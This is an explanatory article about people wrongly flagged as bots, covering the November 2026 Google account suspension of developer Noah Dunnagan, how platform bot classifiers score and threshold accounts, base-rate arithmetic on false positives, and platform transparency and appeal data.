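# Appeals and redress for people wrongly flagged as bots

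## What does it mean to be wrongly flagged as a bot?

Online services use automated systems to find and block accounts run by software. Schools, publishers and marketplaces use related tools to detect AI-generated text and images. Both kinds of system sometimes flag real people or their work by mistake. Those people then have to convince a person or another piece of software that they are human or that their work is their own. Redress is whatever helps them do this, such as an appeal form on the service's own site, a complaint to an outside body or, in some places, a lawsuit.

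### The Google suspension of November 2026

On 28 November 2026 Google disabled an account belonging to Noah Dunnagan, a software engineer at the cloud company Railway. He posted a screenshot on X with the caption "Sigh… my google account got banned", and millions of people saw it. In the replies, he said that Antigravity, Google's app for writing software with AI agents, required an identity check before he could use its models, and that he was banned while trying to complete it (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* reports that this was a secondary account he had created a few years earlier.

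In the notice, Google described the account as one "created or used with multiple other accounts to violate Google's policies", according to Reyes (2026) in *Google Account Suspended?*, which takes the wording from the technology site 9to5Google. Google added that it "might have been created by a computer program or a bot", according to *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, an Ammon News reprint of a TechRadar report. Dunnagan could download his data or press a button marked "Start appeal". *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) says Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027, about eleven months away, while TechSpot puts the waiting period at a year.

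Other developers took the post to mean that they could lose their email by using Gemini, Google's AI model. Steve Ruiz, founder of the drawing-software company Tldraw, wrote that he was "terrified" to use a Gemini subscription. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, replied publicly, "don't be, we will fix, you have my word". Google restored Dunnagan's account within a day.

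On 30 November, the company called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and denied any link with AI use. It said its automated systems look for signs that someone has hijacked or abused an account, "the same way a bank monitors for fraudulent account access", and in rare cases stop a legitimate user. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, blamed "automated account security signals" in a reply that appears in IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). Dunnagan guessed that activating a gifted trial on an account he had not used for a while had looked like fraud.

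The notice and the later explanation do not fit together very well. An account created by a program has no rightful owner, whereas a lock on a hijacked account is meant to protect its owner. Google's phrase about hijacking "or abuse" is broad enough to cover both, so perhaps one system flagged the account and a badly matched form letter went out with the flag, but that is a guess. Either way, Dunnagan was poorly placed to argue, because he did have another account, as many people do, and nothing in the notice pointed to a dormant login and a free trial. He blamed Antigravity, but according to Google he was wrong.

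Google promised to review its systems to reduce such mistakes and to let many more people lift a suspension themselves with a code sent by text message, starting on 1 December by most reports. The code makes a wrong suspension easier to undo but does nothing to prevent one. It also works only if the owner already has a working phone number on file, since Reyes warns that nobody can add one after the lockout.

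Developers were also assured that users who break the rules of Gemini or Antigravity normally lose only that service, after a warning, and that a temporary lock deletes no emails, photos or files. TechSpot reports that users on X disputed the second assurance, some saying they had regained a suspended account and found files and emails missing. Nobody appears to have checked those posts. Sharma points out that the first assurance doesn't resolve the larger complaint, because a false alarm from the security systems can still lock someone out of everything.

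A different complaint was mixed up with Dunnagan's that weekend. Ed Andersen, another developer, wrote that he had tried to pay for fried chicken at a Family Mart convenience store with his Android phone, and that his "entire Google Payments account got frozen". The freeze stopped his AdSense, through which Google pays people for carrying ads, and that removed his YouTube channel from the programme that shares advertising money with creators. Andersen did not say that he had lost his whole Google account. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, shared the post, and Elon Musk then shared Sweeney's. By then it had become a story about people who cannot buy food because Google has suspended them at random.

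Sharma mentions no bot label in Andersen's freeze and no explanation from Google beyond Kilpatrick's reply that he had been in touch, so the case is not evidence about bot detection. It does show how one flag can affect linked services, and Andersen drew the obvious conclusion that Google should block only the service with the problem.

### The terms

A bot is an account or visitor that software operates without a person directing each action. Many bots are harmless, such as an account that posts earthquake alerts, and services mostly object to bots because of what they do. Google says on its help page *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* that extra checks help it confirm that an account's owner is a real person and that bots did not create or use the account "for the purpose of abuse, like spamming".

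A fake account misrepresents who runs it, whether a person or a program operates it. Someone who runs six invented profiles by hand has six fake accounts but no bots. A shop's order-tracking account that is openly labeled as automated is a bot, but it isn't fake. Google's notice to Dunnagan mixed these ideas, referring to multiple accounts in one place and a computer program in another.

"Inauthentic behaviour" is a looser term than either. Platforms apply it to activity they judge automated, coordinated or deceptive, and often give the user no other reason. A user told only this cannot tell whether to prove that they are human, that they are who they say they are, or that they and their friends were not acting on instructions.

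A false positive here is a real person, or a person's own work, that a system flags as a bot, a fake account or AI output. Dunnagan's suspension was a false positive, as Google admitted. Every signal behind a false positive may be accurate. If Dunnagan is right, the account had been idle and he had just activated a trial. The system drew the wrong conclusion from those facts, so it is often a mistake to appeal by arguing that the data is false.

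A challenge is a test that a user must pass to get or regain access to a service. The user may have to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software), enter a code sent by text message, or submit an identity document or a selfie. The identity check in Antigravity was a challenge. Google says on its help page that people who choose not to verify can keep their account but go without certain features. If Dunnagan's check was of that kind, he could have ignored it and lost only Antigravity, but he started it and lost his account partway through.

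Suspension means losing access to an account, temporarily or permanently. The terms for it are inconsistent. Dunnagan wrote "banned", the notice described a disabled account, and Google later insisted the suspension was "temporary". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses "disable" for permanent suspensions. It is hard for users to tell which kind they have, because a suspension only turns out to be temporary once somebody lifts it.

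An appeal is a request that the platform review its own decision, unless the context makes clear that it goes to an outside body or a court. This review may not involve a person. For redress, human review means a decision by a person who sees the evidence and has the power to change the outcome.

### Two mistakes that share a name

People say "they thought I was a bot" about two different errors. In one, a platform mistakes a person's account for one run by software. In the other, a teacher, editor or shop mistakes a person's essay or drawing for AI output, often based on the result of an AI detector, a tool that estimates whether AI made a text, image or recording.

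Bot detection and AI-text detection use different evidence. A platform can judge an account by its behavior, such as when it logs in and from which device, without reading anything its owner has written. An AI detector usually has only the work to go on. Whether an account is a bot is also a separate question from whether its text is AI-generated, because a person can paste AI text into their own account and a bot can repost sentences that people wrote.

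Proof against one kind of flag is therefore no use against the other. A passport helps to show that a real person is behind an account. Drafts of an essay would not have got Dunnagan back into his email. A student whose teacher suspects an essay needs drafts, notes or a chance to explain the argument aloud, and a passport would not help because nobody doubts that the student exists.

The cases also differ in who decides. Dunnagan faced a company's automated systems until his post brought people in. A student normally deals from the start with a person who has seen a score and could in principle be persuaded to change their mind. How much that helps the student depends on how much the person trusts the score.

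### From flag to outcome

Account cases tend to run through the same steps, though not every case has all of them:

1. The system picks up a signal, some fact about the account that also turns up often in accounts run by software or by thieves. A long idle spell followed by a gifted trial would be an example.
2. It combines its signals into a score, an estimate of how likely abuse is. The platform has chosen a level at which it acts, so no single signal needs to be damning.
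3. Past that level, the service either sets a challenge or suspends the account outright.
4. The owner gets a notice. A good one gives the rule and the reason, but as Dunnagan's shows, the reason on the notice may not be the one that the company later gives.
5. The owner appeals, usually through a form.
6. The platform restores the account, or it leaves the suspension in place and may eventually delete the account with whatever is in it.

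The deletion date matters because the account is deleted whether the appeal fails or goes unanswered, and the owner may not know which has happened.

Dunnagan's path was unusual at the fifth step, because Google staff reinstated his account after his post spread, and publicity achieved what the form was supposed to. Sharma notes that he had a viral post and a direct line to someone at Google DeepMind, while most people in his position have only the form. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, described a largely automated appeals process that explains very little and, in some cases, the loss of decades of material. Ammon News repeats their accounts. These commenters have a grievance and are describing their own cases, so their accounts cannot show how common such losses are. El Khyat (2026), in *Google mistook a developer for a bot*, asks whether people should have to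 go viral to get their digital lives back.

Google's expanded text-message check puts a challenge after the suspension, so an owner who passes it doesn't need to appeal. Pichai said that more people could now sort out such problems "in seconds, without waiting on us". Owners who fail the check or cannot take it can still appeal, and their cases are likely to be harder.

### Why platforms filter at all

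Automated accounts and devices are cheap to run in bulk, and some people make a living from them. Google says it checks for bots because of spam and fraud. *Google bans Videostrong over a backdoor built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the same month Google cut off Videostrong, a maker of TV boxes, because 1.3 million of its devices had a backdoor (a hidden way in). Videostrong sold the access to fraudsters, and the boxes faked advertisement views. These bots were visitors and needed no accounts. A service that let such traffic through would be charging advertisers for views by machines.

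Letting bots in does harm, but with any given set of signals, a stricter filter catches more people as well as more bots. The harm of wrongly flagging people is different in kind from the harm of letting bots in, so the two can't be weighed just by comparing the number of people with the number of bots.

A wrong suspension harms one person, while the harm from a missed bot is usually spread thinly across many parties, as with wasted advertising money or unwanted messages. (There are exceptions, such as a bot that empties somebody's bank account.) How much harm a suspension does depends on what the person relies on the account for, which is why the Google case alarmed people who would not have worried about losing a coding tool. A Google account can hold someone's email and photographs, and it receives the password resets for their other accounts. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The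 Pragmatic Engineer*, complained that Google could take all that away with "No warning. No due process."

Wrongful suspensions are also harder for the system to detect than missed bots. A missed bot keeps acting, which gives the system more chances to catch it. A suspended account produces no new signals that could correct its score, so the error remains until the owner gets someone's attention. Advertisers who pay for fake views have contracts and account managers, while a locked-out owner has only a form and may have lost access to the email address where the reply would go.

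## How do automated systems decide that an account is not run by a person?

Platforms keep their current detection rules secret because publishing them would help the people who run bots. Outsiders know how detection works mostly from papers that company engineers, chiefly at Facebook, wrote some years ago, and from academics who built their own detectors for Twitter, now X. The steps probably still happen in the same order, though the details have surely changed.

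These systems also look for different things, though any of them can flag a real person. Facebook's main published classifier looks for abusive accounts, which include fake accounts, hijacked accounts, spam and scams, while the academic tools look only for automation.

Lena, an invented user, repairs bicycles and has had an account on a large social network for four years, which she opens only now and then. One Saturday she organises a charity ride. At seven she logs in from the train on a new phone. At nine a scheduling tool starts posting her announcement, with a link to the sign-up page, to six local groups at ten-minute intervals. At noon she sends friend requests to forty people who have signed up, and in the afternoon she answers questions in English and Polish. She also runs the cycling club's account from a tablet she shares with two other volunteers. In the evening a member of one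 of the groups, tired of the announcement, reports her as a bot.

### The signals

When Lena logs in, the platform sees her network address and device. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that Facebook had by then been running for more than two years. Its inputs include the country and reputation of an address, the accounts registered from it, and the other users of a device. Much of the evidence about Lena is therefore about other people. If somebody else on her mobile network has been sending spam, the address may count against her too, which is one reason people behind shared addresses or privacy browsers run into trouble.

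Facebook tries to stop fake accounts at registration or before they become active, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*, and a batch of registrations from one address is an obvious warning sign. Lena got past that stage years ago. Facebook also rechecks an account less often the more time it has spent active, assuming that a well-used account has already passed many checks. Lena has hardly used hers, so she may get little of this leniency.

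Automated systems also look at the timing and volume of an account's activity. One simple Facebook rule flagged users who sent friend requests too quickly. LinkedIn's *Using deep learning to detect abusive sequences of member activity* (2021) describes a model that checks the sequence of a member's requests to the site for signs of automation. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that posting patterns over time reveal fake accounts better than fixed profile details do. Lena's posts follow a very regular pattern, exactly ten minutes apart.

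Facebook's system relies most on links between accounts. Xu and colleagues compute more than 20,000 features, or measurable facts, from an account's connections, such as the average age of its friends' accounts. They reason that an attacker controls how many friend requests their own account sends, but not how many all of its friends send. This also makes the evidence hard for Lena to contest, because she has no more control over her friends' accounts than an attacker would.

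They also had a practical reason for ignoring facts about the account itself. One feature in an experimental spam model was whether a user posted links. Spammers post links far more than other people, so the model came to rely mostly on that feature and classed almost everyone who posted a link as abusive. It would probably have flagged Lena, who has posted the same link six times.

Academic tools relied more on content. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of Botometer, a free public tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts on how likely they were to be automated. It used 1,150 features, including the length, variety and emotional tone of an account's posts.

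The annoyed group member's report comes last. Facebook treats user reports as noisy and used them as rough training examples for its classifier. It has not made public how much weight a single report has in a live decision.

### From signals to a score

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples which combinations of signals are associated with bots. Early versions of Botometer used a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account posts more than a certain number of times a day, and ends in a vote for bot or human. The score is the share of trees that vote bot, so an account that gets 72 bot votes from 100 trees scores 0.72.

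That does not mean a 72% chance that she is a bot, although Botometer's users very often took it that way, as Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, report. To get a probability, one also has to know how common bots are. The team behind Botometer later added this step, using Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | score) = P(score | bot) × P(bot) ÷ P(score)

Here P(bot) is the base rate, the share of bots among all accounts, which they set at 15%. Suppose that 10% of bots and 2% of people get a score like Lena's. Among 1,000 accounts there are 150 bots and 850 people, so 15 bots and 17 people have that score. Although the score is five times as common among bots, an account that has it is slightly more likely to belong to a person.

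Facebook trains its classifier in two stages because careful labeling takes a lot of work. A neural network first trains on more than 30 million accounts with rough labels, which come from simple rules, user reports and known attacks. It reduces the 20,000 features to a few dozen numbers. A second model then learns from those numbers and from 240,000 accounts that Facebook's specialists reviewed by hand. The system can score an account separately for each kind of abuse, so Lena's account might score low for scams and high for spam.

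### From a score to a lockout

A bot score can classify an account only once someone picks a threshold. Varol and colleagues chose the threshold that classified the most of their labelled accounts correctly. This treats flagging a person and missing a bot as equally bad, which is fine for estimating how many bots there are but much less suitable for deciding whom to lock out. According to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who relay fake news on Twitter, other researchers have used Botometer thresholds from 0.25 to 0.76, so an account that scores 0.5 would count as a bot in some studies but not in others.

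Yang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid a single cut-off where they can and to compare the whole spread of scores between groups. A platform can't do that, because it has to decide what to do about individual accounts, such as Lena's.

Facebook gave flagged users a challenge before deciding whether to disable their accounts. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, point out that on a platform with billions of users, even a detector with 99% precision would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people a day. In the system they describe, a flagged user loses access and sees an introductory screen. Software then chooses a challenge and, depending on the result, restores the account, disables it or sets another challenge. The challenge can be harder when the classifier is more confident, and the time the user takes to solve it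 is another signal.

Suppose Lena's platform challenges accounts that score 0.6 or higher and suspends those that score 0.95 or higher. Lena scores 0.72, so she has to enter a code from a text message. She regains access within a minute because she kept her number when she changed phones. If she had lost the number, she might have given up, and a platform that only counts how many users drop out at each step couldn't distinguish her from a bot that failed the challenge.

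Passing a challenge doesn't prove much either. In August 2018 Facebook had specialists review tens of thousands of accounts that had passed its challenges. They judged as abusive about 41% of those that its strictest bot rules had not caught. So a platform has good reason to keep watching Lena's account after she enters the code.

Some systems lock accounts under a fixed rule, without scoring them. *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) reported in April 2026 that X planned to automatically lock accounts when they first posted about cryptocurrency. A rule like this locks every newcomer to the subject, so the platform has to use a challenge to tell people from bots.

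### How linked accounts fall together

People who run fake accounts tend to run many, and each may look plausible by itself. LinkedIn grouped accounts that shared one or more characteristics and scored each group as benign or malicious, according to a 2016 talk summary from the engineering conference @Scale. Facebook's features based on an account's surroundings have a similar effect, though less directly.

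The club's tablet links Lena's account to the club's and to those of two other volunteers. If one volunteer's account has been hijacked and is sending spam, a system that scores the accounts as a group may act against all four. An appeal in which Lena explains her own behaviour would then not address the reason for the action, and she would have no way of knowing that. Google's notice to Dunnagan mentioned "multiple other accounts", which suggests a link of this kind, though Google never confirmed it.

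In February 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that if no human is tapping the screen, X will probably suspend the account and "all associated accounts", "even if you're just experimenting", Social Media Today reported.

### Why real people land on the wrong side

Some errors come from the human labels used to judge detection software. Varol and colleagues had four volunteers label 3,000 Twitter profiles as human, bot or undecided. The volunteers saw examples of both humans and bots but had no precise instructions. They spent an average of 33 seconds on each account they labeled human and 37 on each one they labeled a bot, and any two of them agreed 75% of the time. When the software disagreed with these labels, that counted as an error by the software.

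Facebook's specialists had much more information, with hundreds of signals for each account, though Kozlov and colleagues concede that the specialists' labels are not perfect. When specialists checked a sample of the rough labels, they confirmed 90% to 95% of them, so the first stage learned from some examples of abuse that were actually ordinary people. A Facebook reviewer's decision to accept or reject an appeal also becomes a training label. This helps if the reviewer is right, but a wrong rejection would train the classifier to treat accounts like the appellant's as abusive.

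Systems also misjudge people when their idea of normal behaviour is too narrow. Yang and colleagues found that classifiers that did well on one collection of accounts often did badly on another. They also observed that human accounts behave more alike than bots do, which makes most people easier to classify correctly but puts those who behave differently at greater risk of being flagged. Varol and colleagues found that the people their system misjudged included unusually active users, people sharing an organisation's account, and people who posted in more than one language. Lena fits at least two of these descriptions on Saturday. The language problem was common enough that the team released a version of the system that ignored language.

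Facebook's specialists used a third label, "empty", for accounts with too little activity to judge. Lena's account was close to empty until Saturday, so one busy day makes up most of the system's data on her. The same day would barely affect the record of someone who posts constantly. But people who post constantly also risk being mistaken for bots. The French team manually checked the 272 accounts in their sample that scored above 0.4, all from a very active group, and suspected only 11 of being bots.

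Bots have also become more like people. In the 2017 data, the scores of human accounts clustered around 0.1, those of older, cruder bots around 0.9, and those of newer bots around 0.6. To catch the newer bots, a platform has to lower its threshold, which makes it more likely to flag people with unusual habits. Chatbots have since cut the cost of a human-sounding bot to almost nothing. Search Engine Journal reported that in July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. As text becomes less useful for identifying bots (and AI-text detectors make errors of their own), platforms have more reason to rely on devices, account history and links, the signals that a flagged person is least able to see.

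### Part human, part automated

Lena wrote the announcement herself and a tool posted it. Researchers call accounts like hers cyborgs. They are hard to classify for any system that must label each account as either a bot or a human, and Varol and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how to label them. Their system wrongly flagged some people who use other apps to post to Twitter for them. The team also excluded every account that the volunteers had marked as undecided, so the most ambiguous accounts were the least likely to be in the training data.

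Overdorf and Schwartz (2020), in *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*, call "person versus program" a false dichotomy. They quote the line "the gradients in between are what matter" from a 2020 Twitter blog post. They also argue that classifiers cannot detect intention, and that many people with fake accounts mean no harm.

X has since moved towards a stricter rule. Bier objected that the 42,000 accounts engaged with users "without a human in the loop". His February warning, about a human tapping the screen, would also cover Lena's scheduled nine o'clock posts if X applied it literally. X was cracking down on AI-run profiles and scraping at the time, so it may never enforce the rule that way, but users cannot tell from the two statements whether scheduling is safe.

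### How well do people spot bots?

People report accounts, label them and review appeals, so it matters how well they can tell bots from people. Two studies from 2026 are relevant.

*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) treats a Botometer lookup as a sign that someone suspected the account of being a bot. The tool's logs from September 2020 to June 2023 contain about 251 million queries, nearly all from researchers and scripts. Removing this bulk traffic left 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts, most of which were checked only once. Elmas selected the 801 accounts that at least five different requesters had checked on the same day, and looked up their status in August 2026. X had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with 12.1% of a sample of 5,000 other checked accounts. Inactive accounts were overrepresented in the comparison sample, and correcting for this raises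 its suspension rate to 12.9%. After adjustment for Botometer score, followers, number of posts, political content and period, the odds of suspension were still 2.28 times as high for the 801 accounts as for the comparison accounts (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 2.91).

So a crowd's suspicion carries some information. Elmas does not claim that it caused the suspensions, and a suspension does not prove that an account was a bot, since X suspends people for many reasons. The accounts were checked only once, in August 2026, so the check would miss anyone whom X had suspended by mistake and then restored. Also, 212 of the 801 accounts came from one burst in January 2023, when users tracked down near-identical accounts with automatic-looking names. Elmas's adjustment for period may not fully remove the influence of this easily spotted batch.

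The same logs show whom people suspect. The typical account they checked was about twice as old as the typical Twitter account and had nearly four times the followers. Checked accounts also posted more about politics and cryptocurrency. Botometer gave 31.5% of them a clearly human score and 16.5% a clearly bot-like one. When many people checked an account that was mostly replying to others, the scores were less bot-like than for any other pattern of activity, and Elmas suggests that these crowds were usually checking a human. Lena's report came from an irritated stranger, which is probably typical.

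Some Botometer users left comments on the results. Those who labelled an account a cyborg gave evidence, such as its posting rate, its politics or apparent coordination with other accounts. Those who labelled an account human mostly said it was their own or that they knew the owner. Such personal knowledge may well be the best evidence there is, but a classifier cannot use it.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, had the advantage of knowing which accounts were bots. They analysed a five-day experiment on DartPost, a research site modelled on real social networks. Of the 305 accounts in the experiment, 225 belonged to Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 80 were bots that promoted opinions such as support for a wealth tax. The bots had learned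 by trial and reward to spread their message without setting off an automatic detector. Participants were supposed to spend half an hour a day on the site and name suspected bots in a daily survey. Nobody told them whether they were right. Only 86 took an active part.

Participants reported 77 accounts as bots. The published proportions imply that 42 were bots and 35 were people. About 55% of the reported accounts were therefore bots, compared with 26% of all accounts. Accounts with one report were bots 47% of the time, compared with 63% for two reports and 86% for four, though only seven accounts had exactly four. All five reports on the first day were of real people, and accuracy did not reliably improve over the rest of the week. The 35 people reported were 16% of the human accounts. The risk was probably higher for visibly active people, since most of the other humans barely took part.

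People and software also agreed on whether an account was a bot only 46% to 55% of the time, which is about what chance would give. Combining their verdicts worked better, reaching 87% precision at best after training on accounts from the experiment. That figure is inflated because about half the test accounts seem to have been bots. One detector that flagged every account had 51% precision, which would be impossible if only 26% of the test accounts had been bots. The sample was small, 84% male and entirely American, and participants faced one type of bot for five days without feedback, so these percentages should not be applied to a real platform.

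La Gatta and colleagues also retrained the detectors each day on the accounts that participants had reported, as a platform might. This improved one detector's performance by as much as 20% on one day but worsened it on two earlier days. The researchers attributed the declines to reports that were too few or too unreliable.

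## How many real people are caught by mistake?

People far outnumber bots on most services, so a detector that seldom misjudges a person can still wrongly flag millions of people. The false positive rate is the share of real people checked whom the system wrongly flags. It is easy to confuse with precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots. A company can truthfully report a tiny false positive rate even when a large share of the accounts it locks belong to people.

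### The arithmetic

A hypothetical service has 1 billion accounts, and 5% of them are bots. Its detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 0.5% of the people. It therefore flags 47.5 million of the 50 million bots and 4.75 million of the 950 million people. One in eleven flagged accounts belongs to a person, even though the detector is right about 199 of every 200 people.

If only 1% of the accounts are bots, the same detector flags about as many people as before, 4.95 million, but only 9.5 million bots, so about a third of the flagged accounts belong to people. When a service removes most of its bots without changing its detector, each later flag is less likely to be correct.

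The base rate also changes with the moment of the check. If 90% of the accounts in a burst of new registrations are bots, the same detector makes hardly any mistakes:

| Bots among accounts checked | Bots flagged | People flagged | People among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 million | 0.5 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| 5% | 47.5 million | 4.75 million | 1 in 11 |
| 1% | 9.5 million | 4.95 million | 1 in 3 |

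The 5% is realistic for Facebook. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, though many of those accounts are not bots. The detector's two error rates are invented for the example.

A false positive rate also needs to be given for a specific time period. If the detector ran once a day and its mistakes fell on people at random, about 84% of users, or some 800 million people, would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. If it misjudged the same people every day, the number would stay at 4.75 million. Real systems must fall between these figures, probably much closer to the lower one, because the habits and shared addresses that cause a wrong flag are usually still there the next day. This means fewer people are wrongly flagged, but those who are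 tend to be flagged repeatedly.

### How many accounts the platforms remove

An X executive told British MPs that the company suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for platform manipulation and spam. Cluley (2026), in *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*, compares this with X's roughly 300 million monthly users. In the first half of 2024, X suspended 464 million accounts for spam and 5.3 million for all other reasons (Fortune, 2024).

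On 9 April 2026, during what X presented as a major purge, Nikita Bier said X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, or about 300,000 a day, according to Social Media Today. The average for 2024 was much higher, at about 1,500 a minute. Perhaps X now stops more bots before they get an account, or perhaps Bier counted only bots while the 2024 total included every kind of spam and manipulation.

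Meta's numbers are larger still. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems found 99.9% of them before any user complained. The quarterly total had been 1.4 billion a year earlier and 687 million in the spring of 2025. For 2025 as a whole it was about 3.5 billion, according to a tally of Meta's data by VAB, a trade body for video advertising, which PPC Land (2026) reports. (VAB's members compete with Meta for advertising money, but the counts are Meta's own.)

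Multiplying such totals by an error rate gives absurd results. If one in eleven of those 3.5 billion accounts had belonged to a real person, more than 300 million people would have lost a Facebook account in a single year, which would not have gone unnoticed. Meta's count excludes blocked registrations, but the company often catches fake accounts within minutes of their creation, when most of the accounts under suspicion probably are fake. So the top row of the table is a better guide to those removals than the other two rows.

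X's European figures support the same conclusion. Between April and September 2024, X automatically suspended about 2.2 million accounts in Bulgaria for manipulation and spam, nearly five times its 448,000 logged-in monthly users there. Few of those accounts can have belonged to ordinary Bulgarian users. The risk to someone with an old account depends on how the system treats such accounts, and neither company's totals separate old accounts from new ones.

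### What the companies publish about their mistakes

The fake accounts page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common fake accounts are, how many Meta acted against and what share it found before users reported them. It has no figures for appeals or restored accounts. Meta also counts a personal profile set up for a business or a pet as fake, so some people whose accounts it removed broke a rule without being bots or meaning any harm.

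The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish more data on their moderation. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of that year in the EU, when Meta terminated 106.3 million accounts under the heading "Account Integrity", 97% of them automatically. Users filed 2.84 million complaints about these terminations, and Meta restored 556,764 accounts, more than 3,000 a day. That is about 0.5% of the number terminated, although Meta had closed some of the restored accounts before this period.

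This is the closest thing to an error count for fake accounts at Meta, but it has two weaknesses. First, the heading presumably covers most of Facebook's fake accounts, but the report doesn't list them separately. Second, a restored account isn't always a corrected mistake. Meta says of a related measure, the share of automated actions that it later reverses, that some restorations do not correct an error and some errors never lead to a restoration. That share was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. The count also leaves out people who were wrongly removed and never complained.

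Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures don't apply to accounts, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which introduced the measure, defined it as the share of content removals that were correct. According to that report, about one removal in ten was wrong, and Meta wrongly removed less than one in a thousand of all the pieces of content people produced. Both rates count the same mistakes, but the second is about a hundred times lower because it divides them by everything on the platform, most of which nobody suspected of anything.

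An average can also obscure a short rise in errors. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled false positives for a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Meta did not give the number of posts or users affected.

X's *Global Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024 leaves the company's largest category, spam and platform manipulation, out of its main enforcement totals. People wrongly flagged as bots would usually fall into that category. X's EU report does include it. Over the six months from April 2024, X automatically suspended about 79.9 million accounts in EU countries for manipulation and spam, and fewer than 19,000 after a person had reviewed a user's report. X uses appeals and successful appeals to measure possible error.

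The share of suspensions reversed on appeal depends on who appeals as well as on who was wrongly suspended. Among automated spam suspensions of English-language accounts, 0.3% were appealed and X reversed 16.4% of those, or about one suspension in 2,000. For Spanish the rates were 10% and 8.3%, or about one in 120. X is unlikely to be 17 times as careful with English speakers. A simpler explanation is that a lot of English-language spam comes from operators who open new accounts instead of appealing, which makes the error rate look tiny.

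X's statements about particular episodes leave similar gaps. After a faulty spam filter flagged real users in March 2026, X said it had reinstated 99% of the affected accounts (PiunikaWeb, 2026), but that percentage is of little use without the number of accounts. When X removed 42,000 accounts for chatbot replies that July, Search Engine Journal quoted a user who posted that X had flagged his account as spam and reinstated it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. This single case does not show how many others there were.

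### A test from outside

Researchers cannot run Facebook's or X's detectors, but for years anyone could run Botometer, an academic tool that scored Twitter accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, checked how it scored real people. The results are dated, since most of the tests are from 2018 and 2019 and both the tool and the platform have changed, but nobody has looked more closely at the individual people behind a list of supposed bots.

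Researchers tested Botometer, a bot-detection tool, on accounts whose owners were known. They counted any score above the midpoint of its scale as a bot, as most users of the tool did. In April 2018, Botometer misclassified 47% of the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter. A year later the figure had dropped to 0.4%, which they suspected was because Botometer's makers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. Error rates were higher for other groups in May 2019, when Botometer misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed real bots, classifying as human 60.7% of those in Botwiki, a public collection, and 36% of those on a list from New Scientist.

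Lists of famous or professional users are not a fair sample of the public, so Gallwitz and Kreil also re-examined two peer-reviewed studies that had used Botometer to count bots. The first had estimated that up to 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties were bots in 2017. When they repeated the method in 2019 with the same cut-off, the figure was 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They sorted these accounts by score and checked every 2,500th by hand, 109 in all, looking at posting times, the apps used and conversations with other users. They found no bots among the 109. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, which was enough for a near-maximum score. One of these accounts belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account and never got a reply.

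For the second study, of tweets about vaccines, the original researchers shared their list of 197,971 supposed bots. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of these accounts, but 11 had since disappeared. They judged that people ran 116 of the remaining 121, with no sign of automation. These people included a paediatrician and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five accounts were partly or wholly automated but harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs.

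The study scored about 5.1 million accounts. If the sample is representative, Botometer wrongly flagged only around 3.7% of the people among them. Yet 96% of the accounts it flagged belonged to people because the group contained so few bots, an example of the base-rate problem.

Their theoretical objection is that counting bots in this way is circular. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible calls an account with features x a bot only when

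P(bot) × P(x | bot) > (1 − P(bot)) × P(x | human).

The researcher wants to measure P(bot), the share of accounts that are bots, but moving the cut-off amounts to assuming a different value for it. A researcher who expects many bots and sets a low cut-off will therefore find many.

Botometer's makers have a partial defence, because both studies relied on a single cut-off, which Yang and colleagues advise against. Gallwitz and Kreil also object to the later score, which assumes that 15% of accounts are bots. They say that this figure came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody had checked it by hand. They also cite a study of vaccine attitudes that apparently used the later score and found, on checking, that 67 of the 68 accounts the score had flagged were people.

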